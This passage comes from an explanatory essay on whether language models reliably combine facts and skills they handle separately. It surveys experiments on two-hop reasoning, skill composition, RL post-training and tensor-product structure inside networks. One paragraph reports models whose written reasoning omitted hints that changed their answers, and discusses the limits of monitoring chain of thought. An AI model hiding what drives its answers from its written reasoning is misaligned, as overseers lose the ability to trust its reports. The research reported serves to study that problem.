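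On the remaining questions, the best models could combine the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The country result is good evidence that models can take two steps internally, but success with one type of intermediate answer is weak evidence of success with another. A tester who had only tried questions that go through a country would be far too confident about the Olympics question, which goes through a year.

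Some questions involve two steps without appearing to. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) treats answering a factual question in another language as a combination of knowing the fact and knowing the language. There is evidence that models convert such a question into a form shared between languages, retrieve the answer and then express it in the language required. A model can fail to answer even if it knows both the fact and the language. Ruling out such failures directly for 1,000 facts and 20 languages would require checking 20,000 combinations.

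The model may not work through longer chains in the order of the question. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions with two to four steps that two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, had answered correctly. They copied activations into a separate prompt that made the model put their content into words. For four-step questions, the final answer first became readable from Llama's activations at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. This suggests that the model did not use the first intermediate answer to reach the final one, though it may have held the intermediate answer earlier in a form the technique missed.

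Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They did not see the reversed order in two-step questions, so evidence from two-step questions may not apply to four-step ones.

### Invented facts

A tester can exclude shortcuts more reliably by making up the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 sets of two people and a city. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on both facts in every set, using 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps. They then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 sets.

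The models had learnt the separate facts, and with written steps they answered most of the combined questions. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included thousands of examples of how to answer this kind of question.

Storing the facts in the wrong order does not seem to be enough to explain the models' failure. A model can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has identified Hay, so the fact about Russ's marriage has to be in an earlier layer than the fact about Hay's birth. But if facts ended up in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have got about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also put the facts in the right order by training the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, but the model still did no better than chance. Training the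 model to represent the intermediate person in its middle layers did not help either, because it learnt to do so only for the people in the training questions.

The models did much better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was real and the other invented. For example, Llama learnt that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had to name the creator of her favourite language. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and got roughly 20% of the combined questions right. This is very strong evidence of reasoning in two steps, because no text in its training could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator. But the score is less than a third of what Llama could have achieved by combining all the facts it knew.

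Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is the form of the intermediate answer. From the first fact, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and from the second it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer the combined question, the model must use the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two forms may not match. If they don't, the stability premise fails, because the second part receives a form it was never tested on, even though a tester would call both forms "Hay".

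### A fact in the wrong layers

Researchers can study this problem more closely in small networks, because they can choose all the training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-step questions. The questions used 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared in training only on their own. They then tested the network on new two-step questions, and repeated the experiment with a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice.

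| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | About 100% | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in training questions | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in training questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network had difficulty with the second fact. When it gets a question about a single fact, such as where Hay was born, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers pass it on to the output. When the question is where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers have to identify the spouse as Hay, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace. If that fact appeared only on its own in training, the upper layers have never learnt to look it up.

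Zhang and colleagues supported this account by fitting a single matrix that converts the activations at layer 5 into those at the last layer. The matrix worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers do little with them, but much less well for two-step questions. The looped network avoids the problem because it uses the same weights for both lookups. Looping also worked on Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, although less well. A looped version of the GPT-style network answered 79% of questions correctly when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination before, and 66% when neither fact had.

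This result is a particular problem for the argument from tested parts. Asking where Hay was born tests a lookup in the lower layers, but the combined question needs a lookup in the upper layers. The tester describes both lookups as the same part, although the network uses different weights for each. In the looped network, both lookups use the same weights, so passing the test is much better evidence that the lookup will work in the combined question.

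Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with short biographies in English. They invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on their biographies. The networks learnt about 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

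The researchers then added two-step statements about some of these people to the training data, and trained the network to answer questions about three quarters of those people. In the best version, it got 76% of two-step questions about the remaining quarter right. It never got more than 2% right for people who had not appeared in a two-step statement. On their own, two-step statements helped only if they left out the friend's name, perhaps because the questions left it out too. The network still got almost no three-step questions right, whichever person they were about.

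Karmim and colleagues conclude that a network can combine facts about people only if those people appeared in combinations during training. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) provides a counterexample. Some facts in its small network's training data also appeared only in isolation, but the researchers added a second copy of every isolated fact with a placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. The network eventually learnt to combine the facts that had never appeared in combinations.

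The repair failed if the training data contained no two-step questions. It also failed if only the uncombined facts had second copies, probably because nothing then connected the new position with the questions the network had practised. It worked partially when just some of the uncombined facts had second copies. Venuto and Venuto conclude that the gap is not a fundamental limit of the architecture, and they have shown this for a small network with two steps. Testers of a commercial model can't apply this finding because it depends on how each fact appeared in the training data, which they don't know.

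### Losing the combination while keeping the parts

Most of these small networks learnt only to predict the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They first designed a looped network that passes the intermediate answer to its second run in the same form as an ordinary input token. When trained to predict only answers, the network got 99% of two-step questions right at its peak, even when the questions combined facts it had seen only on their own, and it kept this ability.

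When the same network had to predict every token, its accuracy on these questions rose to an average of 78% and then fell to 49% by the end of training. The six runs ended between 14% and 86%. Throughout the decline, the network still got all the single facts right. It also found the intermediate answer in most cases, and supplying the correct one barely helped. Zhang and Chen traced the loss to the second step but could not fully explain it.

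This network would have scored full marks on tests of the single facts before, during and after the decline. If larger models can behave this way, a tester cannot assume that a combination still works after further training just because the parts do. Whether they can is uncertain, since the network was tiny and all its sentences followed two fixed patterns. A plain looped network also failed completely in this experiment, though one had worked well for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to their own training data, which had fewer two-step sentences for each fact.

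### What written steps change

Balesni and colleagues' models could combine the facts about Russ and Hay when they wrote out the steps. Once a model writes that Russ is married to Hay, Hay's name is part of the input to its next forward pass. The model then only has to answer where Hay was born, which it has already done correctly in a test. Because the second step gets its input in the same form as in that test, the stability and coverage premises are both much easier to defend.

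When the model writes out its steps, the tester can also check each one. If the model writes that Russ is married to Kim and that Kim was born in Showing, the final answer is right but both steps are wrong, which the tester would miss by looking only at the answer. The model still has to choose the right steps and put them in the right order, but the tester can now see those mistakes too. Writing out the steps does not guarantee success, since o4-mini still has a gap of 18%.

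All this assumes that the model relies on what it writes. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Exame also reports a later objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful were faithful by other measures. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends monitoring written reasoning but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful.

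A tester can check whether a model relies on a written step by changing that step. If the tester replaces "Hay" with the name of another person whose birthplace the model can give correctly, a model that uses the step should answer with that person's birthplace instead. This is like replacing Texas with California inside the network, except that the tester changes the written text.

The compositionality gap can be evidence that a model relies on its written steps. If the model does no better than chance without them but usually succeeds with them, it must be getting something essential from them. This reasoning works for the invented facts about Russ and Hay, but not for a question the model can answer immediately, because the written steps might be a separate account of an answer it reached another way.

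According to the business news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed intermediate steps. Testers therefore have fewer steps to check, and less reason to believe that the model needed the ones it wrote. Developers could instead use a fairly small model that writes out long reasoning, which OpenAI had earlier found can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to check, but it uses more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

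## Skills tested alone and then combined

Even if a model writes out every step, small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose two parts are each right 98% of the time and behave the same in combination as they did alone. Both are right in 98% of cases if they always fail on the same inputs, 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98) if their failures are independent, and 96% if they never fail on the same input. These differences are small, but with a hundred such parts, all are right in 98% of cases if they always fail on the same inputs and in only about 13% if their failures are independent.

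| Number of parts | Each part right | All right if failures never coincide | All right if failures are independent | All right if failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 96.04% | 98% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

Predicting the whole from these figures requires all five premises. The parts' test scores apply to the combination only if each part behaves as it did in the tests (stability) and gets the kinds of input used there (coverage). Even if every part is right, the answer is right only if the task needs nothing else (task), the model uses those parts (mechanism) and it joins them correctly (combination). Multiplying the scores gave accurate predictions for the two halves of Tong and colleagues' routes, but not for the whole routes.

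### Inputs that come from another part

A part's error rate depends on its inputs, and in a combination those inputs come from other parts. Suppose a part fails on every negative number and on nothing else. It will score 99% on a test in which 1% of the numbers are negative. If another part then feeds it negative numbers half the time, it will be right only 50% of the time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, proved a bound that allows for this:

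P(failure) ≤ C × ε, where C is the largest value, over all situations c, of [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c)

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems, T is the number of steps in the combined task, and a situation c is a skill together with a kind of input. The share of single-skill problems that involve c is q(c). Among combined tasks in which the model has made no mistake before step t, the share that involve c at that step is μ_t(c).

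The example with negative numbers has one step, and C is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The bound on failure is 50 × 1% = 50%, which is also the true failure rate. If a task has ten steps and the inputs at every step have the same mix as the tests, C is 10. With an error rate of 1%, the model then fails at most 10% of the time, so it succeeds at least 90% of the time, which matches the table. If the combined task can involve a situation that never occurs in the tests, C is infinite and there is no bound.

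The bound uses the same error probability for a situation in every combination where it occurs. It therefore depends on the stability premise, which researchers can test by checking whether a skill still works when another skill is present.

### Two learned skills in one prompt

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes an unusually direct test of this kind. The researchers froze a model's weights and, for each new skill, trained a block of 20 vectors that makes the model perform the skill when inserted into the prompt like 20 extra tokens. This setup should suit an argument that relies on tested parts, because the researchers can insert, remove or replace each skill separately, and they specify which skills to use and in what order.

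Six of the skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. In training, each skill appeared alongside operations the model could already perform, such as reversing the string, but never alongside another new skill. Six other skills edit short records, for example by abbreviating a first name or doubling a total.

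The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. Standalone accuracy, P_A, is the share of inputs for which the model gives the right result of skill A when the prompt contains only A's block. Combined accuracy, C_A→B, is the share for which it gives the right result of applying A and then B when the prompt contains both blocks. If both skills work as they did alone and fail independently, combined accuracy should be P_A × P_B. The researchers also tried two separate calls to the model, where the first prompt contained A's block and the second contained B's block and the first call's output.

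| Model | Task | Both skills in one call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Digits | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Digits | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Digits | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | Digits | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Records | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Records | 1.1% | 100.0% |
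| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Records | 2.0% | 99.0% |

For digits, the product of the standalone accuracies was 100% on three of the models and 88.5% on the largest, where one skill had failed to train properly in one of three runs. With that run excluded, the largest model got 98.1% right over two calls. All 27 ordered pairs of digit skills scored far below the product of the standalone accuracies on every model.

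The second call shows that B can handle the outputs A produces, so unfamiliar digits cannot explain the failures in one call. However, two calls also give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the difference between the columns does not measure interference alone.

### Looking for a simpler explanation

The models could combine operations in one call. When the researchers paired a new digit skill with an operation it had appeared with in training, median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. The failures therefore depend on which skills the model has to combine.

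Adding a second block also moves the first one further from the digits, and this distance alone can stop a skill from working. When the researchers left an empty gap of 20 position numbers after a skill's block, in 63 of 66 cases a skill that had worked at least 80% of the time left its mark on fewer than 20% of outputs. They therefore retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half the prompts. On the smallest model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and still worked when 20 random vectors followed it, but median accuracy was 0.3% when another trained skill followed it.

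To test whether trained vectors do more harm than random ones only because they are larger, the researchers replaced the second skill with random vectors of exactly the same number and size. On the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill survived the random vectors but not the trained ones in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. Gemma and the largest Qwen model showed this pattern in only 9 and 12 pairs respectively, mostly because the random vectors also did serious damage. Size and number are therefore not enough to explain the failures on the two smaller Qwen models, and the evidence from the other two models is inconclusive.

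### Two blocks for the same operation

The researchers then retrained each digit skill alongside some of the other learned blocks, on the two smaller Qwen models. The skills reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% when combined with those blocks, but the median was 0% on both models for operations not included in the retraining.

The researchers then replaced the familiar partner blocks with different blocks for the same operations. All blocks for an operation start from identical vectors and differ only in which training examples the researchers happened to sample. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy when the blocks were combined fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on the other.

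This is strong evidence against the stability premise in this setting. A programmer can replace one sorting function with another that passes the same tests, and the rest of the program will still work. The argument from tested parts treats a network's skills as interchangeable in the same way, because it relies only on their test results. Here, two blocks passed the test for the same operation, but only one worked with a given partner. Whether a combination works must therefore depend on some property of the blocks that the test does not measure.

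The researchers required a score of only 90%, so the original and replacement blocks may have made different mistakes. Those differences could not explain the drop, because two skills that are each right 90% of the time should both be right at least 80% of the time. The first skill's effect was reliably visible in 21 of the 27 pairs on one model and 19 on the other with its original partners, but in only 3 and 1 with the replacements, although neither the first skill nor its input had changed.

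A related test used reversal, which the 1.5-billion-weight model could already do. The researchers trained a new block to reverse strings, and it got all 2,000 test strings right. Like the built-in operation, it usually failed on strings of nine digits. They then placed each version after each of the six digit skills, using three training runs per skill, which gave 18 cases. With the built-in reversal, the first skill's effect remained in at least 96.9% of outputs in every case. With the learned block, it remained in fewer than 20% of outputs in 16 cases. The built-in reversal had been present when every skill was trained, so this comparison cannot show whether the learned block did worse because it was learned or because it was unfamiliar.

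### How far the result reaches

These models are small, the tasks are artificial, and few people give models skills in the form of 20 trained vectors. The researchers added the replacement test after seeing other results, and ran it on two models with one training method. They looked inside the models for a common cause of the failures and found none. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about two skills that a large model learnt together in ordinary training, and the success with familiar partners suggests that such skills may combine much better. But the experiments are a clear counterexample to the idea that good scores on separate skills are enough to show that the skills will work together.

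Berthon and colleagues reported earlier that independently trained skills of this kind can work together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeats one of their experiments and gets overall scores of 27% to 49%, consistent with theirs. But the model was right only 12.5% to 13.6% of the time when a shift came before a conversion of odd and even digits, and 44.0% to 89.8% of the time when the order was reversed. The correct answer is the same in both orders, so a tester who pooled the results would miss this difference.

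Repairing a combination can also damage its parts. The researchers retrained one block of a failing pair on eight examples of the combination. Accuracy on the pair rose, but the retrained block's median accuracy on its own task fell to between 0.9% and 23%. When they also trained it on the original task, its median accuracy on that task stayed at 88.9% or above. On the smallest model, they then repaired skills with 256 examples for each of several pairs. The repaired skills averaged 90.4% on those pairs but 10.4% when a different skill came first. After any such repair, a tester would need to retest the part alone and in its other combinations.

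### Skills described or demonstrated in text

Because people usually tell a language model what to do in words, the researchers also wrote a short document for each record-editing skill, with a procedure and two worked examples. With these documents, the largest model got 70.2% of combinations right in one call, compared with 2.0% for the learned blocks. It did best, at 91.7%, when the two skills edited different fields of the record. When both skills changed the same total, accuracy was 62.7 percentage points lower in one call than over two calls.

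Loading documents that the model did not need also lowered its accuracy. When all six were loaded instead of the relevant two, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 39.2% on combinations and from 97.6% to 84.6% on single skills. Testing each document separately would miss this effect, which matters for systems that load many written skills at once.

Demonstrations of single skills can also make a combined task harder. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve open models prompts that mixed three kinds of example. Some showed that an asterisk before two words means replacing each with its opposite, so "dry lie" becomes "wet stand". Others showed that a hash sign after two words means swapping them. A few used both signs. The model then had to apply both rules to a new pair, turning "rich humble" into "proud poor".

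More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills usually lowered accuracy. For one older Llama model with 13 billion weights, average accuracy across nine such tasks dropped by 7.5% as the number of examples of each single skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation they saw, the more likely they were to perform that one alone. They seem to have matched the signs in the question to those in the examples without detecting that both operations were needed.

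Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not reliably fix this. One model correctly turned "grow respect" into "shrink disrespect" in the first step, then applied both operations in the second step instead of only swapping the words. Liu and colleagues had more success when they labelled every example with the steps it illustrated and put question marks in place of the missing steps. With 30 examples of each single skill and two of the combination, this method raised average accuracy for eleven of the twelve models, in one case from 71.2% to 87.5%.

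These failures mainly concern the combination premise. The models had the relevant knowledge and could give the opposite of "dry" when asked in ordinary words, but they did not identify which operation applied at each step. The experiment did not include the strongest models of its time, and its arbitrary signs make the task's structure harder to see than an ordinary instruction would.

### Training on pairs

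Researchers had noticed that models have difficulty combining skills before any of these experiments. In Skill-Mix, a benchmark from Yu and colleagues, a model has to write a text that displays several specified skills at once, and models do worse when they have to combine skills. Zhao and colleagues later showed that small models can improve by training on such combinations, and that the improvement extends to new combinations.

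The most detailed evidence that models can learn to combine skills comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights to apply 25 functions that transform text. For example, one function puts brackets around every letter, and another removes repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not infer from the names what they did.

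After the model had learnt all 25 functions, the researchers divided them into two groups. They trained the model further on functions from one group and tested it on functions from the other. The model could write out its reasoning but no longer saw the definitions. They compared reinforcement learning with a form of imitation in which the model trains on its own correct answers.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
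|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If its errors had been independent and nothing else had gone wrong, it would have got about 81% of pairs right, more than three times its actual score. So even with written reasoning, its scores on single functions were a poor guide to how well it combined them. On problems with three functions, more than half of its answers ignored that there were several functions to apply.

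Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function, which tests of individual functions can reveal. The model also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, although it had never trained on more than two.

The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task, reaching a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. Reinforcement learning on the text functions raised accuracy on problems with three numbers from about 17% to 35% in a model that already had the basic skills for this task. A model without those skills failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn combining as a skill in itself, but needs the basic skills before it can use it.

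### Does the model need to see combinations first?

Training on combinations also helped in later experiments, but the results differ on how much a model must already have learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, with each answer feeding into the next problem. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included chains of two. Otherwise it did not improve at all, although it could solve the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

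The disagreement may come partly from where training started. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model sometimes gets right, so it can teach the model little if the model never succeeds. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could often solve if it had many attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both kinds of training on the same task.

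In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) agree with Yuan and colleagues. Their small transformer first learnt basic rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, it solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when it was allowed many more attempts then. Imitating correct answers helped only at first.

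Training on parts and training on combinations also give different results in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but the improvement almost never carried over to problems that needed two of them together. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers instead trained models of four sizes on two-part problems made by joining existing ones. These models scored 69% to 80% on three-part problems, compared with 40% to 70% for models trained on the original problems.

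A model that succeeds with some new combinations may still fail with others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the same kind of number puzzle as Yuan and colleagues and recorded the structure of each solution. After reinforcement learning, models could produce calculations with structures they had not met in training. But they remained unreliable on calculations nested mostly on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), and did worse on these than on others of the same depth. A tester would therefore need to sample different structures as well as different numbers of steps.

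### From the whole back to its parts

He and colleagues trained one version of each model on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, and another version on sequences of these operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations often improved those operations but gave little or no improvement on sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences considerably and usually improved single operations about as much.

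The difference was largest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the single operations these tasks require, but the accuracy of the version trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly 0% on the whole task as the problems got longer. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped steeply. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small trial in which a model had to call one or several software tools.

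Success on a whole task is better evidence about a part than success on the part is about the whole. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, the model cannot make such mistakes more often than it gets the whole task wrong. A model that fails 2% of combined tasks therefore gets the first step wrong in at most 2% of them. This limit stays the same however many steps there are, whereas a limit on whole-task errors worked out from the parts gets weaker with every part added. The condition does not hold for the network that adds 110 when it should add 100 and then subtracts 20 after doubling, because the second step cancels the mistake in the first.

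## Structured parts found inside networks

Test scores alone rarely show whether a network reuses its parts, so researchers also look for the parts themselves. They may look in the activations for a consistent way of storing items and their positions, or in the weights for separate groups that do different jobs.

### The binding problem

One simple way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1) and "chase" is (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 4), because order makes no difference to a sum. A network that stored only the sum would lose the information about which animals were doing the chasing. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the problem of linking each item to its position.

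A network could avoid this by using unrelated vectors for "cats" as the subject and "cats" as the object, like Hinton's separate features for John as the lover and John as the beloved. But it would then need a separate vector for every word in every position.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out a more economical solution, originally as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each position in a structure is a role, such as subject, and the item that occupies it is a filler, such as "cats". Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of numbers is the tensor product of the two vectors, written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these products:

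Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose the subject role is (1, 1), the object role is (1, −1), and "cats" and "dogs" have the same vectors as before. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| dogs ⊗ subject | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
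| cats ⊗ object | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and a simple calculation recovers which word fills either role. Multiplying each row of the grid by the vector (½, ½), number by number, and adding the two products gives the subject. For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and the second gives 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), which is "cats". The same calculation on the other sentence's grid gives (3, 1), which is "dogs". Using (½, −½) instead gives the object.

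This works because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied in the same way with the subject role and 0 with the object role, which leaves only the subject's filler. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain that such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a sum of multiples of the others. If the object role were (2, 2), no vector could give 1 with one role and 0 with the other. Two-dimensional role vectors therefore allow exact recovery for at most two roles, so adding the verb would require a third dimension.

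In this scheme, "cats" has the same vector whether cats are chasing or being chased, and the subject role works the same way for every noun. The stability premise requires this of stored information. Smolensky showed how to design a network with such representations, but not whether an ordinary network would learn them in training.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor products in networks not designed to contain them. Their simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. The network's encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector.

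The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles might be. Here the fillers are letters, and a role might be a letter's position counted from the left. They then train the following formula to match the encoder's vectors as closely as possible:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The formula includes the matrix W and the vector b in case the network stores a tensor product in a stretched, rotated or shifted form. Training finds W, b and the filler and role vectors. The researchers then give the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's. If the decoder still reverses the lists correctly, the formula has captured everything the decoder needs.

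When each role was a letter's position counted from both ends, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in all ten training runs. Counting only from the left worked badly, although it seems a natural way to describe a list. Defining each role by the neighbouring letters also did worse than counting from both ends, even though it used 729 roles instead of 21. The formula's success therefore does not come just from having many adjustable numbers.

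McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four network designs and three tasks, and the formula averaged at least 97.3% in every case. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. For these networks, a formula that ignored order could replace the encoder fairly well. The structure in a network's vectors seems to depend on what its training required, so a tester cannot assume that a network represents positions just because the input has them.

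### Full stops in seven language models

Language models are harder to analyse because they produce a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, since it is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence or list. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The largest model has 27 billion weights.

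For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. It was always right on simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", and its accuracy was usually above 85% on word lists and above 50% on complex sentences. When they gave this network the formula's vectors instead, its accuracy stayed perfect on simple sentences, hardly changed on lists, and rose on complex sentences. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on complex sentences rose from 71% to 96%.

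McCoy and colleagues think that the models follow the tensor-product pattern only roughly, and that the formula removes the noise. In a similar experiment with simple sentences, Zhang and McCoy found that the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in three language models' full-stop vectors. The rest may be noise, or information that a list of words and positions leaves out.

These experiments show that another network can extract the structure from a model's vectors, but not that the model itself uses it. For example, a language model's vector at the full stop might encode the structure of each sentence even if none of the model's later computation uses that information.

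### GPT-OSS with its vectors replaced

To test whether a model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS with the formula's and let it answer. They did this at every token and in all 25 layers, except for the fixed instructions, which they left unchanged. They used six tasks: short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences.

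In the best formula, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "the", "spy" and "helped". Each word has a role that specifies both its own position and the position of "helped". With this formula, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Formulas in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the vectors must also hold context that the model needs.

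This is much stronger evidence than the full stops, because GPT-OSS itself produced the answers. But the formula describes only the vectors, not how the model builds them or how it gets from the vectors for 7, −6 and 3 to the answer −11. A tester would need other evidence to determine whether the model has a reliable multiplier.

### Changing one part at a time

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to replace one pair with another. McCoy and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS. For the expression −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's contribution for 3 in its position and added the contribution for 8 in the same position, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. They could also edit the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to make the model behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

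They tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a list in computer code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
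| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

These results support the mechanism premise, because the model's answers depend on the parts that the researchers changed. They also support the stability premise to some extent, because the same contribution for "polite" as a subject's adjective works in many different sentences. But an average of 90.3% is well short of what a programmer would expect after changing a variable's value. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them.

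To test whether the edits change a word's grammatical position or only its place in the sentence, the researchers used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but change its grammatical position differently. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place makes it describe the direct object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it away from the direct object. If only the place in the sentence mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. They usually failed on the other sentence of the pair, although in a few cases they worked around half the time. The model therefore represents grammatical position, but not completely separately from word order.

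Some of the parts are also spread across the vectors of many tokens. When the researchers changed a filler only in the vectors of the word itself, the edit worked almost as well as when they changed it everywhere. When they changed a role in this way, success dropped substantially. This means a word's identity is mostly in its own vectors, but information about its position in the structure is more spread out. Examining only the vectors for "polite" would miss much of the information about whom it describes.

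### Pairs withheld from the analysis

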